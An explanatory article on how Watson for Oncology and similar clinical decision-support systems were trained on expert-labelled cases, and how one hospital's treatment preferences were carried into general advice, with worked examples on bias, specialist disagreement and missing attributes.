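# Clinical AI trained on expert cases: how one hospital's preferences become general advice

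## What does it mean to train a clinical system on expert cases?

A clinical decision-support system is a computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns advice about their care. In cancer medicine, the advice is usually a treatment or a ranked list of treatments. Cancer doctors have more to read than they can manage, and *Advancing the adoption of oncology decision support tools in Europe* presents these programs as a response to the growing number of publications and newly approved therapies.

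Programmers build such systems in two broad ways. They can turn published treatment rules into a flowchart, which the program follows to an answer using details such as the patient's age and the tumour's size. OncoDoc, an early program for breast cancer, worked like this, and according to *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* it also showed the doctor the decision tree behind its advice. Alternatively, programmers can give the software example patients, each paired with the treatment that somebody considers right, and let it work out a rule that fits them. If a few specialists supply the examples, the rule will reflect their habits as well as their knowledge, and a doctor at another hospital who reads the output can't easily separate the two. The best-documented system of this kind is Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial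 Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York trained and IBM sold to hospitals in Asia, Europe and the Americas.

### How doctors settle on a treatment

Most treatment decisions start from a guideline, a professional body's published treatment recommendations for each kind of patient. The main American set comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). A guideline often lists several acceptable treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor. Doctors can also consult other sources, and *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists guidelines alongside journals, subscription advice websites, and hospitals' and insurers' own "pathways" programmes.

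For difficult cancer cases, hospitals convene a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several disciplines. It typically includes a surgeon, a radiation oncologist, a medical oncologist (who prescribes the drugs) and the people who read the scans and tissue samples. One of them describes how the illness first appeared, what the tests found, how far the cancer has spread and which mutations the tumour carries. The group then debates the treatment and agrees on a recommendation, which the treating doctor takes back to the patient.

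British hospitals call the same thing a multidisciplinary team meeting. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that supports these meetings. They describe the meetings as the standard of care for complex cancers and cite research that links well-structured ones to better survival. They add that a badly organised meeting may be worse for a patient than no meeting.

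A tumour board usually starts with the guideline and then considers whether it fits the patient. In a study covered by the review, Dutch researchers compared boards' decisions on 355 patients with breast, colorectal or prostate cancer with those of Oncoguide, a flowchart system that follows guidelines. The two agreed, wholly or partly, for 88% to 95% of patients, depending on the cancer. When the boards disagreed with Oncoguide, they mostly gave reasons such as the patient's other illnesses, unusual features of the tumour, or a place in a clinical trial.

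All this takes time. Ross and Swetlitz (2017) investigated Watson for Oncology for the medical news outlet STAT in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which Scientific American republished. At Manipal Hospitals in India, they found a board of 20 physicians who typically studied their cases for a week and discussed them for an hour. One of the board's doctors said that for every case it discussed, there were five it could not get to. A program that answers in seconds has an obvious appeal there.

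### Early disease, late disease and thin evidence

Early cancer is still in the organ where it began, perhaps with some spread to nearby lymph nodes, and a surgeon can often remove it in the hope of a cure. Metastatic cancer has reached distant parts of the body, and treatment usually aims to slow the disease and ease its symptoms. Doctors give adjuvant treatment, commonly chemotherapy, after surgery to kill cancer cells the surgeon may have missed and lower the chance that the cancer returns.

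Doctors group drug treatments for advanced cancer into lines, numbered in the order they try them. If the cancer grows despite the first line, or the patient cannot tolerate it, they move to a second, then a third. Doctors often disagree about how to treat the same patient, and the STAT investigation reported that they disagree especially widely about the second and third lines, where the evidence of benefit is slimmer.

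Evidence gets slimmer with each line of treatment because clinical trials compare treatments in large groups of similar patients, and those groups become harder to assemble. Some patients die or become too ill for further treatment, and the rest have had different earlier treatments. If doctors have three reasonable drugs for the first line and three for the second, patients who reach the third line have nine possible treatment histories, and a result from one history may not hold for another. A better first-line drug also changes who needs a second line, so the patients in older second-line trials may differ from those now in the clinic.

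Software has the same limitation. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports that the system returned no recommendation for certain lung cancers, including those that had a driver mutation (a genetic change that makes the tumour grow) and had progressed during treatment for metastatic disease.

### One patient as a row of data

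Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. Each example, or training case, consists of attributes and a label. The attributes are the recorded facts about the patient or tumour that the system uses, such as age or stage. The label is the answer attached to the case, which here is the treatment an expert chose.

Rubinstein and Matos (2026), in *SynDocDis*, give a real patient whose doctors took the case to colleagues in a professional chat group. They collected it for another purpose, as raw material for artificial discussions between physicians, but it makes a good training case once it is laid out as a row:

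| Age, sex | Fitness | Cancer | Stage | Surgery | Adjuvant treatment | Inherited mutation | Label: add a PARP inhibitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69, male | Performance status 1 | Pancreatic adenocarcinoma, two tumours | T2 N0 M0 | Whole pancreas removed | FOLFIRINOX | ATM | No |

Performance status 1 means the man is up and about but not fit for strenuous work. The stage code means he has a tumour of moderate size (T2), no cancer in the lymph nodes (N0) and no distant spread (M0), so this is early disease. The question was whether to follow FOLFIRINOX, a chemotherapy combination, with a PARP inhibitor, a drug that blocks one of the ways cells repair their DNA. All four colleagues who replied were against it. One explained that the only evidence for the drug came from patients with a different mutation, in the BRCA genes.

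A training set might contain a few hundred such rows, each pairing a case's attributes, x, with its label, y. The learning algorithm searches for a rule f that minimizes the total mismatch between f(x) and y across all the training cases. For a new patient, the program applies f to the patient's attributes and displays the result as its advice.

Training treats the label y as the correct answer and does not test whether y was the right treatment. If the four colleagues had all favoured the drug, the same algorithm would have learned to recommend it.

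The row also omits the reason for the answer. "No, because trials found harm" and "no, because nobody has run the trial" mean very different things to a doctor, but both are recorded as "No". A fact without a column cannot affect the advice, and this row has no column for the patient's own wishes or the price of the drug. Doctors entered more information than this into Watson for Oncology. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* mentions symptoms, laboratory results, imaging, pathology and earlier treatment, among other things. A longer row describes the patient more fully but still leaves things out.

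### Where the label comes from

The label for a case can come from a guideline. The person who prepares the case looks up what the NCCN, for example, recommends for such a patient and enters that. Anyone can check the label against the published text. But guidelines don't cover every case. Wu and colleagues report that in another test of Oncoguide, on 109 patients with colorectal cancer, the program and the board agreed in 81% of cases, and that in 92% of the disagreements there was no guideline recommendation to follow.

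An expert can fill those gaps, since an experienced oncologist will have an opinion about almost any patient. Four such oncologists provided the label for the man with pancreatic cancer. An outsider cannot tell how much of such a label rests on trials, how much on experience, and how much on usual practice at the expert's own hospital.

The third source is what happened to treated patients, such as whether the cancer came back and how long they lived. These outcomes seem closest to what everyone wants to know, but such labels take years to collect, and each shows the result of only one treatment choice. If the man goes without the drug and relapses after two years, his record doesn't show what would have happened with the drug. To estimate that, researchers have to compare him with patients who did get it, and those patients may have differed from him in other ways from the start.

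### Where the patient comes from

The patient in a training case can be real or invented, whatever the source of the label. A real case comes from the record of someone doctors treated. A selected case is a real one that a person chose, perhaps because it was typical or instructive, or just because the file was complete. Selection changes the mix of patients. If the trainers prefer textbook patients, the training set will include few people with both cancer and failing kidneys, even though every record is genuine.

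A synthetic case describes an invented patient, and such cases can be made in different ways. MSK's doctors devised the ones for Watson for Oncology, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) evaluated a treatment-planning system called OncoBrain, using cases that OpenAI's GPT models drafted and expert evaluators edited until they were clinically plausible. *OncoSynth* (2026) uses software that learns from data on lung and breast cancer patients in SEER, an American cancer registry, and generates artificial patients who keep the main statistical properties of the real group.

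These methods put different things into the data. In OncoSynth the registry largely determines how often an 80-year-old with a large tumour turns up. When doctors write the cases, their own picture of the clinic determines it. Invention also narrows the choice of label. A patient whom a doctor has made up never relapses and never dies, so the label has to come from a guideline or from an expert. (OncoSynth can simulate the effects of treatment, but only because its model learned them from real patients.)

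### Watson for Oncology

Watson was the IBM question-answering computer that beat human champions on *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM later sold a cancer product called Watson for Oncology. A doctor or nurse entered a patient's details, and the system sorted the possible treatments into recommended, for consideration and not recommended. When the project began, Memorial Sloan Kettering said the system would draw on the hospital's "vast repository of cancer case histories" and be "outcome and evidence-based". The 2017 investigation found that the recommendations followed the treatment preferences of the hospital's physicians, and that the system was not trained to learn from whether patients lived or died.

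The main dates are these:

- 22 March 2012: MSK and IBM announce their agreement, in a press release that Engadget's *Watson lends a helping hand to cancer research, partners with Memorial Sloan-Kettering* (2012) reprinted. Work has already begun on lung, breast and prostate cancer.
- About 2014: IBM starts to sell the system.
- September 2017: STAT publishes its first investigation. By now more than 50 hospitals on five continents have agreements to use the product, but only two hospitals in the United States have adopted it. The foreign customers include Bumrungrad in Thailand, Manipal in India and Gil Medical Center in South Korea.
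- July 2018: STAT publishes its second investigation, which draws on internal IBM documents. IBM says that 230 hospitals use the system.
- June 2019: Song (2019), in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis*, reports that the product is quickly losing popularity in Korean hospitals.
- 21 January 2022: IBM agrees to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022). IBM has also withdrawn Watson for Oncology.

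Published accounts disagree about where the system's labels came from. Wu and colleagues describe a knowledge base that experts drew mainly from NCCN guidelines and MSK's clinical expertise. An Amsterdam group writes in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* that the software selected treatments from consensus guidelines and that MSK's specialists then refined the selection through training. According to the IBM documents that STAT obtained, the recommendations rested on a few specialists' expertise for each cancer instead of "guidelines or evidence". The documents deserve more weight here because they come from inside the company that built the product, and STAT's reporters had also watched MSK doctors decide among treatments in a training session. Still, the accounts overlap more than they seem to, because MSK's doctors know the guidelines and for many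 patients will choose the treatment the guidelines recommend.

Who wrote the label matters mainly for patients whose treatment has been tested in few trials, or whose guideline allows several treatments. In those cases, the system can learn the preferences of the few experts who supplied the cases and labels. A tumour board can ignore advice it dislikes, but Scientific American describes UB Songdo, a hospital in the Mongolian capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed the system's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

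## How was Watson for Oncology taught to recommend treatments?

MSK's doctors and IBM's engineers taught Watson for Oncology one cancer at a time. The doctors chose the attributes that mattered for that cancer, put together training cases, and sorted the possible treatments for each case into three colours. The engineers then adjusted the software until its colours matched the doctors'. CancerNetwork's *IBM Watson Collaboration Aims to Improve Oncology Decision Support Tools* reports that Andrew Seidman, a breast oncologist and one of MSK's lead trainers, called this an "apprenticeship model" in a 2016 talk. He meant that the computer would learn from one patient after another, as a young doctor does.

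### Choosing the attributes

For breast cancer, the list had 270 attributes. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts had verified these as facts a doctor needs to tailor treatment. They include family history, other illnesses, genetic test results, earlier treatment and how well the major organs work. The program used only the attributes relevant to each patient.

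The doctors also told the engineers which attributes mattered most. MSK's specialists ranked features of a medical history, such as the tumour's location, and then ranked the published studies of each therapy, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Daniela Hernandez and Ted Greenwald, reproduced in *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary* (Low, 2018).

The team originally planned for the software to find the attributes itself. *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract on work by MSK, IBM and the insurer WellPoint, describes a lung cancer prototype set up to read doctors' notes and extract the relevant facts. Seidman admitted in the 2016 talk that this turned out to be much harder than answering quiz questions. The ASCO Post's *Computer-Based Support May Allow Physicians to Spend More Time* reports that by September 2017 Seidman was telling oncologists to expect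 to spend five to seven minutes entering each patient's information.

### Writing the cases

The 2013 lung prototype was trained on 945 cases, 420 of them "manufactured" by the team and 525 from anonymised patients. Internal IBM slides obtained by STAT give the number of cases for eight cancers as of July 2017, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The drop from 945 to 635 lung cases fits MSK's statement that IBM moved from historical to synthetic cases during development, although Seidman still described a mixture of real, composite and made-up patients in September 2017.

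According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer. Andrew Norden, the IBM Watson Health executive who presented them, also objected that the number of cases had been "determined without statistical input".

A program that learns from a few hundred labelled cases has much less information than a trainee doctor who sees the same number of patients. Seidman pointed out in the 2016 talk that a cancer specialist sees only 200 to 400 new patients during subspecialty training. By that standard, 635 lung cases is a lot, and even 106 is not unreasonable. But trainees already have years of medical education, and their teachers explain the reasons for a decision.

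The training cases were spread thinly across the possible patients. An early pilot version asked for about 20 attributes. If each could take only two values, there would be 2^20 possible patients, or a little over a million. The program doesn't need a case for each one, because many combinations are very rare or call for the same treatment, and a learned rule is meant to fill the gaps between examples. But it has few examples of how uncommon problems affect treatment. If one patient in 50 has failing kidneys, and the cases keep to that proportion, then 106 ovarian cases include about two such patients, and the program has to learn from those two how kidney failure changes the treatment of ovarian cancer.

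A statistician could have checked whether the program had enough training cases. One standard method is to train it on 50 cases, then 75, then 100, and each time measure its accuracy on cases it has not seen. If accuracy is still rising at 100, the program needs more cases. Norden proposed that statisticians help set a minimum number, but STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted the idea.

### Sorting treatments into colours

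Watson marked recommended treatments green, treatments for consideration orange (or yellow, in some accounts), and treatments it did not recommend red. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* defines green as a treatment with strong evidence, while *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, some of whose authors worked for IBM, defines it as the approach MSK prefers. When good trials have established which treatment is best, both definitions apply to the same treatment.

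STAT's reporters saw what happened without such trials when they sat in on a 2017 training session for bladder cancer, described in their account in Scientific American. Five IBM engineers sat across a table in Manhattan from three oncologists: a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a specialist in drug treatment. A few minutes in, the group discussed whether the system should recommend removing the bladder when cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, the surgeon, said that the operation seldom cures such patients and that, in his experience, it was not associated with longer survival. The group then turned to another option, more chemotherapy combined with radiation.

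Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, called this "the hard part of this whole game". The doctors had no randomised trial to consult, and "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence," she said. But they had to give the system an answer, so they carried on through a long series of patients. They had plenty of evidence for some, but for many others they had little, or the right choice depended on what the patient would want. The reporters don't say which colour the doctors gave the bladder operation.

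### Adjusting the software until it agreed

Once the software had some cases to learn from, the doctors began checking its recommendations. According to OncLive's *IBM's Watson has Potential Partnership With Oncologists* (2017), the MSK oncologists and the software each rated every possible treatment for a case as green (a first choice), yellow (acceptable) or red (ruled out), and the team compared the ratings. Most disagreements were over whether a treatment was green or yellow. The team dreaded a red-green disagreement, in which one side recommended a treatment the other had ruled out.

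MSK's experts reviewed and scored more than 550 test cases during the initial training for breast cancer. When the software "misfires", Seidman told the September 2017 audience, "we look under the hood" and make changes. Hernandez and Greenwald report that the engineers kept tuning the output until it agreed with the doctors' judgement.

Seidman said the doctors sometimes realised that "Watson got that one right and we got it wrong." The procedure could therefore expose an individual doctor's mistake, if the doctors recognised it, but not a habit that all the trainers shared.

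### What MSK's own tests found

MSK and IBM published their early results as conference abstracts of only a few paragraphs each. *Beyond Jeopardy!* reports that the lung prototype was becoming more accurate and that all its treatment plans followed guidelines. In 11% of cases, though, doctors had to deal with a dangerous metastasis before starting the standard treatment, a step the guidelines did not spell out. The team filled such gaps with MSK's own practice.

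In 2014 Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein described a pilot in which six oncologists from MSK's regional network, who had not helped train the program, tried it on breast and colorectal cases. They saw some value in it but found it slow, partly because some of the 20 or so attributes were irrelevant to their patient. They also wanted to know more about how it scored and ranked the treatments.

Kris, Gucalp and colleagues (2015) then tested Watson on real patients in *Assessing the performance of Watson for oncology, a decision support system*, using 20 cases from the practices of two MSK lung specialists. All the patients had come in during 2014 for advice on their first drug treatment, and their doctors had all the information they needed to decide.

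The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* reports results from MSK's early studies. The system's recommendations matched MSK's more than 90% of the time for stage I to III breast cancer, but only 50% of the time for lung cancer. For 16 patients with advanced lung cancer, the system classed 88% of the treatments they had received as either recommended or for consideration. The 88% is probably so much higher than the 50% because it also counts second-choice treatments.

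Sixteen patients is a very small test. If 88% means 14 of the 16, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 97%. The test should also have been easy, because the MSK doctors who taught the system had treated these patients. A 50% match in lung cancer is therefore a poor result, and it suggests that by 2015 the system had not yet fully learned even the choices of the doctors who taught it.

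### The studies beside the recommendation

A doctor who asked the finished product for advice saw journal articles next to each suggested treatment. Many readers would assume that the program had based its suggestions on those articles. IBM encouraged that assumption. The caption to an IBM illustration in The ASCO Post describes the system as ranking treatments by the level of supporting evidence curated by MSK.

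STAT's reporters found that Watson's advice came from the training doctors gave it, and that the program then searched the literature, some of it selected by Memorial Sloan Kettering, for studies to support that advice. Suwanvecho and colleagues likewise call the training cases the system's "source of ground truth", and say the program searches a collection of journals and guidelines for evidence that matches a case.

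Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and it recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug. Kang normally saw taxanes used only after the cancer had spread to the nodes. The study that Watson displayed to support its recommendation had tested the drug in patients whose cancer had already spread there.

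A program reasoning from that study would have had no grounds to recommend the drug to Kang's patient. The mismatch would make sense if training led the program to recommend a taxane and a separate search then looked for a paper showing that taxanes work. The advice may still have been reasonable. Perhaps MSK's doctors gave taxanes to some patients with clear lymph nodes because their tumours looked aggressive. Kang could not find out, because the program could not explain why it had chosen the drug for that patient.

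### Release and updating

IBM sold Watson for Oncology while its training continued. The training had gaps even within a single cancer. In a 2018 study of 638 breast cancer patients, researchers at Manipal Hospitals had to leave out four uncommon tumour types because the system had not been trained on them.

The Chinese colorectal study reports that MSK's team updated Watson's database every one to two months in 2017, and IBM told STAT in July 2018 that it had made 11 releases in the past year. But Norden criticised the system in his slides as slow to take in new findings and guideline changes, and Mark Kris, the lung specialist who led the training at MSK, agreed that updating had been "a struggle". Kris said that after one conference presentation, treatment guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer changed within a week. The software could not change that quickly because,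 as he put it, "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases."

Watson was hard to update because it learned from cases. An engineer can update a flowchart program by replacing the old drug with the new one in the relevant box, but in a system trained on cases, somebody has to find every case in which doctors marked the old drug as the right answer and relabel the treatments. If the new drug suits only patients with a certain mutation, the case descriptions must include that mutation, and the doctors may need to write new cases to show when it matters. The engineers then have to tune the software again and check that they haven't made its advice on other patients worse. This was bound to take time, because each cancer had only one or two doctors working on it, and they all had patients to see.

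John Kelly, a senior vice president at IBM, told The ASCO Post in 2017 that Watson had once taken six to nine months to learn a new cancer and now took about 30 days. But STAT's reporters, who watched the bladder cancer training that year, described it as a months-long process. Kelly may have been counting only the software's share of the work.

### What remains unknown about the algorithm

IBM has never published a full description of how the software turned a patient's attributes into colour-coded recommendations. The best public source is an online supplement to the Manipal study. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, found from it that the program received each patient as a row of attribute values, or feature vector, and passed it to a machine-learning engine that the supplement did not identify. Coiera guessed that the core of the product might be a statistical classifier, a program that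 learns to sort such rows into categories, despite the talk of a machine that reads medical text.

Seidman described the method differently in 2017, as "case-based reasoning and deep learning". Case-based reasoning finds the stored cases most like the new patient and adapts their answers. Deep learning fits a large network of adjustable numbers to all the cases at once, and usually needs far more than a few hundred of them. A strange recommendation would be easier to trace with case-based reasoning. A single badly labelled case could decide the advice for every similar patient, but an engineer could find that case and correct it. In a deep network, the effect of that case would blend with the effects of all the others, so the error would be much harder to find.

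It is also unclear how much of the work people did by hand. Seidman's "alterations" could mean adding cases, changing the weight of an attribute or writing a special rule to force the right answer. Coiera raised a similar question about the work done at the hospital. At Manipal, two senior oncology trainees read each patient's file, picked out the facts the program required and chose a value for each. The researchers did not check whether the two would have chosen the same values for the same patient. Coiera suspected that the trainees had done the hard part, finding and interpreting the information, and left the software the easier task of sorting the result.

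## How does one hospital's preference become a machine's recommendation?

Engineers tuned Watson for Oncology until its colours matched the ones MSK's doctors had chosen. IBM never revealed which algorithm the software used, but any program that passes that test copies how those doctors choose, whether it runs on a deep network or hand-written rules. When good trials have settled how to treat a patient, the program reproduces medical knowledge, but otherwise it reproduces what MSK usually does.

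### What the program learns

Statisticians call a doctor's way of choosing treatments a policy and write it π(a | x), the probability that the doctor picks treatment a for a patient with attributes x. If MSK's doctors would give drug A to 80 of every 100 patients with the same attributes x, then π(A | x) is 0.8. The labels are samples from this policy. A program that fits them well learns π, or a simplified version that always picks the treatment the doctors choose most often.

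A patient wants the treatment with the best expected outcome. This is the treatment a that maximizes V(a, x), the average result, say in months of life, when patients with attributes x receive treatment a. V does not appear in the training data, because each case contains attributes and a label but no outcome.

MSK's doctors may prefer drug A to drug B for a certain group of patients even though no trial has tested which keeps those patients alive longer. They would then write the same cases with the same labels whichever drug was better, and the engineers would build the same program from them. The program would recommend A even if B was better, and a cleverer algorithm would not change that.

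Other fields have the same difficulty. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) is about learning from past human decisions, such as judgements of whether a child is at risk of maltreatment or whether a patient will recover neurologically. It does not treat these decisions as a gold standard, because experts find the questions very hard and often get them wrong. It suggests that a program should perhaps aim to improve the expert's decision instead of automating it.

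Copying can also exaggerate a preference. If a program shows only the most likely choice, an 80% preference at MSK becomes a 100% preference in the product. Watson's colours reduced this effect because the trainers could mark the second drug as "for consideration", but the screen didn't show doctors how close the two choices had been.

### Why more cases do not remove the bias

Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, denied that MSK's role created any bias. Scientific American quoted her as saying, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have," referring to patient cases and millions of articles and studies. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

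Her claim is easy to test on paper. Take one kind of patient, and let p be the share to whom MSK's doctors would give drug A. Let q be the share to whom cancer specialists in general would give it. The program estimates p from n independently labelled cases, and the average squared distance between its estimate and q is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − q)²

The first term is random error, which comes from having only a limited number of cases. The second is the gap between MSK and everyone else, and it does not contain n. With invented figures of p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the two parts come out like this, in percentage points:

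| Labelled cases of this kind | Typical random error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 30 |
| 100 | 4 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 30 |

More cases from the same doctors give a more precise estimate of what those doctors prefer. IBM would have needed different data, such as labels from other hospitals, to close the gap between their preferences and those of doctors elsewhere. It would have needed data on patient outcomes to find out which drug works better.

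The articles don't support DiSanzo's claim, because the software looked them up to accompany advice that the training had already fixed. The system also had at most a few hundred training cases per cancer, so it had a lot of random error in addition to the gap.

### A hundred patients at two hospitals

In an invented example, two hospitals each choose between treatments A and B for the same 100 patients. In 60 cases, the evidence clearly favors one treatment, and every competent doctor follows it. The other 40 cases are contested, meaning that competent specialists who know the same evidence choose differently. The training hospital gives A to all 40, while the second hospital gives A to 20 and B to 20. If engineers build a model that perfectly copies the training hospital's choices, it will recommend A in all 40 contested cases, and the second hospital will notice that 20 of those recommendations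 differ from its own choices.

| | Cases | Program's choice | Second hospital's choice | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence decides | 60 | Proven treatment | Proven treatment | 60 |
| Contested | 40 | A in all 40 | A in 20, B in 20 | 20 |
| All | 100 | | | 80 |

The program's recommendations would match the training hospital's decisions in all 100 cases, but they match the second hospital's in 80. In the contested cases, where a doctor is most likely to want advice, they match the second hospital's decisions half the time, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

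None of the 20 mismatches proves that anyone made a mistake. If a trial later finds that A is better for all 40 patients, the second hospital would have done better to follow the program, but if the trial favours B, following the program would have moved 20 patients to the worse treatment.

### How far specialists really disagree

The figure of 40 is made up, but researchers have measured how much specialists disagree about identical cases. *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025) sent the cases of five patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, to tumour boards at 20 German hospitals and one Austrian one. The most popular recommendation for each patient came from a median of 33% of the boards, or 7 out of 21. The median rose only to 48% when the researchers counted treatment before and after surgery as the same and ignored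 whether a board had added hyperthermia (heating the tumour).

Within each hospital, though, the doctors rated their consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average. The boards were told to assume that every patient was fit and wanted the fullest possible treatment, so frailty and personal wishes can't explain the differences between hospitals. This is strong evidence of institutional preference, a hospital's habitual choice among treatments when research doesn't show which is best. The sample was small, at five patients with a rare cancer, and the doctors were rating their own agreement. But if MSK's doctors agree with each other nearly that much, recruiting ten trainers from MSK instead of two would have changed few labels.

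Lung cancer specialists disagree too. *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoeijmakers, Heineman and colleagues, 2020) compared what 11 Dutch boards recommended for the same 10 patients with locally advanced disease. On average, two boards chose the same broad treatment 57% of the time. The researchers chose difficult cases, so boards would presumably agree more often on typical patients.

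Specialists do agree more on easy cases. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* (Cortinovis, Canova and colleagues, 2026) describes an international survey about whether surgeons could remove particular lung tumours. Specialists largely agreed about tumours that were clearly removable or clearly not, and agreed less about those in between. The 100-patient example assumes this pattern, but we can't tell from studies like these how large the contested group really is.

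### Where the preference gets in

A hospital's preferences most obviously enter a program through the labels. Licata, Viale and colleagues (2023), in *Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations*, asked 16 breast oncologists in Italy and the United States whether they would add chemotherapy to hormone treatment for the same 30 patients with early breast cancer. The most reluctant oncologist recommended it for 8 patients and the keenest for 23, so a program that copied the keenest would recommend chemotherapy for 15 more of these patients than one that copied the most reluctant. The oncologists' country made almost no difference, but those who had recently finished training recommended chemotherapy in 62% of cases, compared with 44% for those with at least 15 years' practice. MSK had so few trainers for each cancer that the program's recommendations could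 depend a good deal on who they were.

The choice of attributes also matters. Licata and colleagues later gave the same oncologists one more fact about each patient, a score from a genetic test of the tumour that helps predict whether the cancer will return and whether chemotherapy will help. On average, two oncologists disagreed about 27% of the patients before seeing the score and about 7% afterwards. The group had split eight to eight over one patient, a 41-year-old woman, but 14 of the 16 recommended chemotherapy once they knew her score. Some of what looks like preference is therefore the result of missing information, and if the trainers leave the score out, the program has to learn from the guesses doctors made without it.

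Cost and travel are likely to be missing. Suppose, in another invented example, that treatment A means daily radiotherapy for six weeks and B means one operation. Two hospitals both give A to patients who live nearby and B to those who live far away. At the training hospital 90% of patients live nearby, and at the other hospital 30% do. With no column for distance, the program sees a crowd of similar patients, nine in ten of them labelled A, and recommends A to everyone. At the second hospital this advice is wrong for 70% of patients, even though the two hospitals follow exactly the same policy. In symbols, with u for the missing fact, the program learns

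π(a | x) = Σ π(a | x, u) P(u | x), summed over the values of u

where P(u | x) describes the training hospital's patients. Something like this may have happened with money. Scientific American cites researchers at a 2017 breast cancer conference in South Korea, who reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended.

An attribute can also contain a judgement before it reaches the program. The Dutch lung boards had identical scans and reports, but two of them assigned the same overall stage only 64% of the time. A doctor who enters "stage IIIA" has already made a contestable decision, which the program uses as a fact.

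MSK said that IBM's synthetic cases were meant to represent groups of real MSK patients, who are generally affluent. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, objected that such cases leave out the economic and social problems of patients in poorer countries. She expected the system to learn "race, gender, and class bias" and to make it harder to spot. This can happen without anyone intending it, because doctors who never write a case about a patient who can't afford the second month of a drug never have to decide what to recommend for that patient.

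The program can rank only the treatments on its list. Some of the sarcoma boards recommended hyperthermia and others did not. If the trainers' hospital doesn't offer hyperthermia, the trainers may leave it off the list, and the program will colour the remaining treatments as usual. A doctor elsewhere would see a green recommendation and no sign that an option was missing.

The weight that experts give to particular studies is harder to see. Suppose an American trial of 200 patients finds that treatment A raises the survival rate by 4 percentage points compared with treatment B, while a European trial of 800 patients finds that A lowers it by 2. An expert who counts every patient equally gets an average of (200 × 4 − 800 × 2) / 1,000, or −0.8 points, and prefers B. A second expert reads the same two papers but trusts the American trial enough to count its patients three times. That expert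 gets (600 × 4 − 800 × 2) / 1,400, or about +0.6 points, and prefers A.

Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that contains the oncology department at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, told STAT that Watson put too much stress on American studies and too little on big European and international ones, in an article republished by Scientific American. MSK answered that the literature it supplied included The Lancet, the BMJ and other international journals. This reply addresses whether journals were left out, but Jensen had complained about how much weight the studies received.

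Finally, every recommendation serves a goal, and patients have different goals. Suppose treatment A gives people with an advanced cancer 24 months of life on average, with constant nausea, and treatment B gives them 20 months without it. For a patient who values a month with nausea at 0.9 of a good month, A is worth 21.6 good months, so they should take A. At 0.7, A is worth only 16.8, so they should take B. The break-even value is 20/24, or about 0.83. A doctor who marks A green for all such patients has assumed that they all value a month with nausea at more than 0.83 of a good month, probably without thinking of it as a number.

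Doctors disagree about treatment even when they imagine themselves as the patient. *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies* describes a survey that asked oncologists at a university how they would proceed if they had cancer. For many cancers, there was no consensus. The oncologists worked together and presumably knew the same studies, so the researchers suspected that personal values played a part.

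### An unapologetic bias

Seidman, the MSK trainer, acknowledged that the hospital's preferences went into the system. He called them "a very unapologetic bias" and said they rested on a vast amount of experience, which he described as "the next best thing to prospective randomized trials". He said MSK followed the clinical evidence where there was any and otherwise gave its own view. He wanted to share that experience with doctors who would never see thousands of patients with a rarer cancer.

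This is a good defence. A doctor has to choose a treatment now, and the trial that would show which is best may never happen. A general oncologist who has seen three such patients would be sensible to ask a specialist who has seen three hundred, and nobody objects when that happens by telephone. At the Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, the alternative to MSK's habits was the judgement of a generalist with little or no cancer training.

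*Defining Expertise* (2024) gives a formal version of this defence, starting from the idea that doctors try to give each patient the best treatment. If they have some skill at it, the treatment they prescribe more often is probably the more effective one. In that case π carries information about V, and the two-worlds story was too strict, because MSK's doctors would be more likely to prefer A in the world where A works.

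How much the doctors' preference tells us about which drug is better depends on how good they are at this particular choice. Suppose that A and B start out equally likely to be better, and that the doctors prefer the better drug with probability r. When they prefer A, the chance that A is better is r. Their preference therefore raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.8 if r is 0.8, but doesn't change it if r is 0.5. We can't work out r from the labels.

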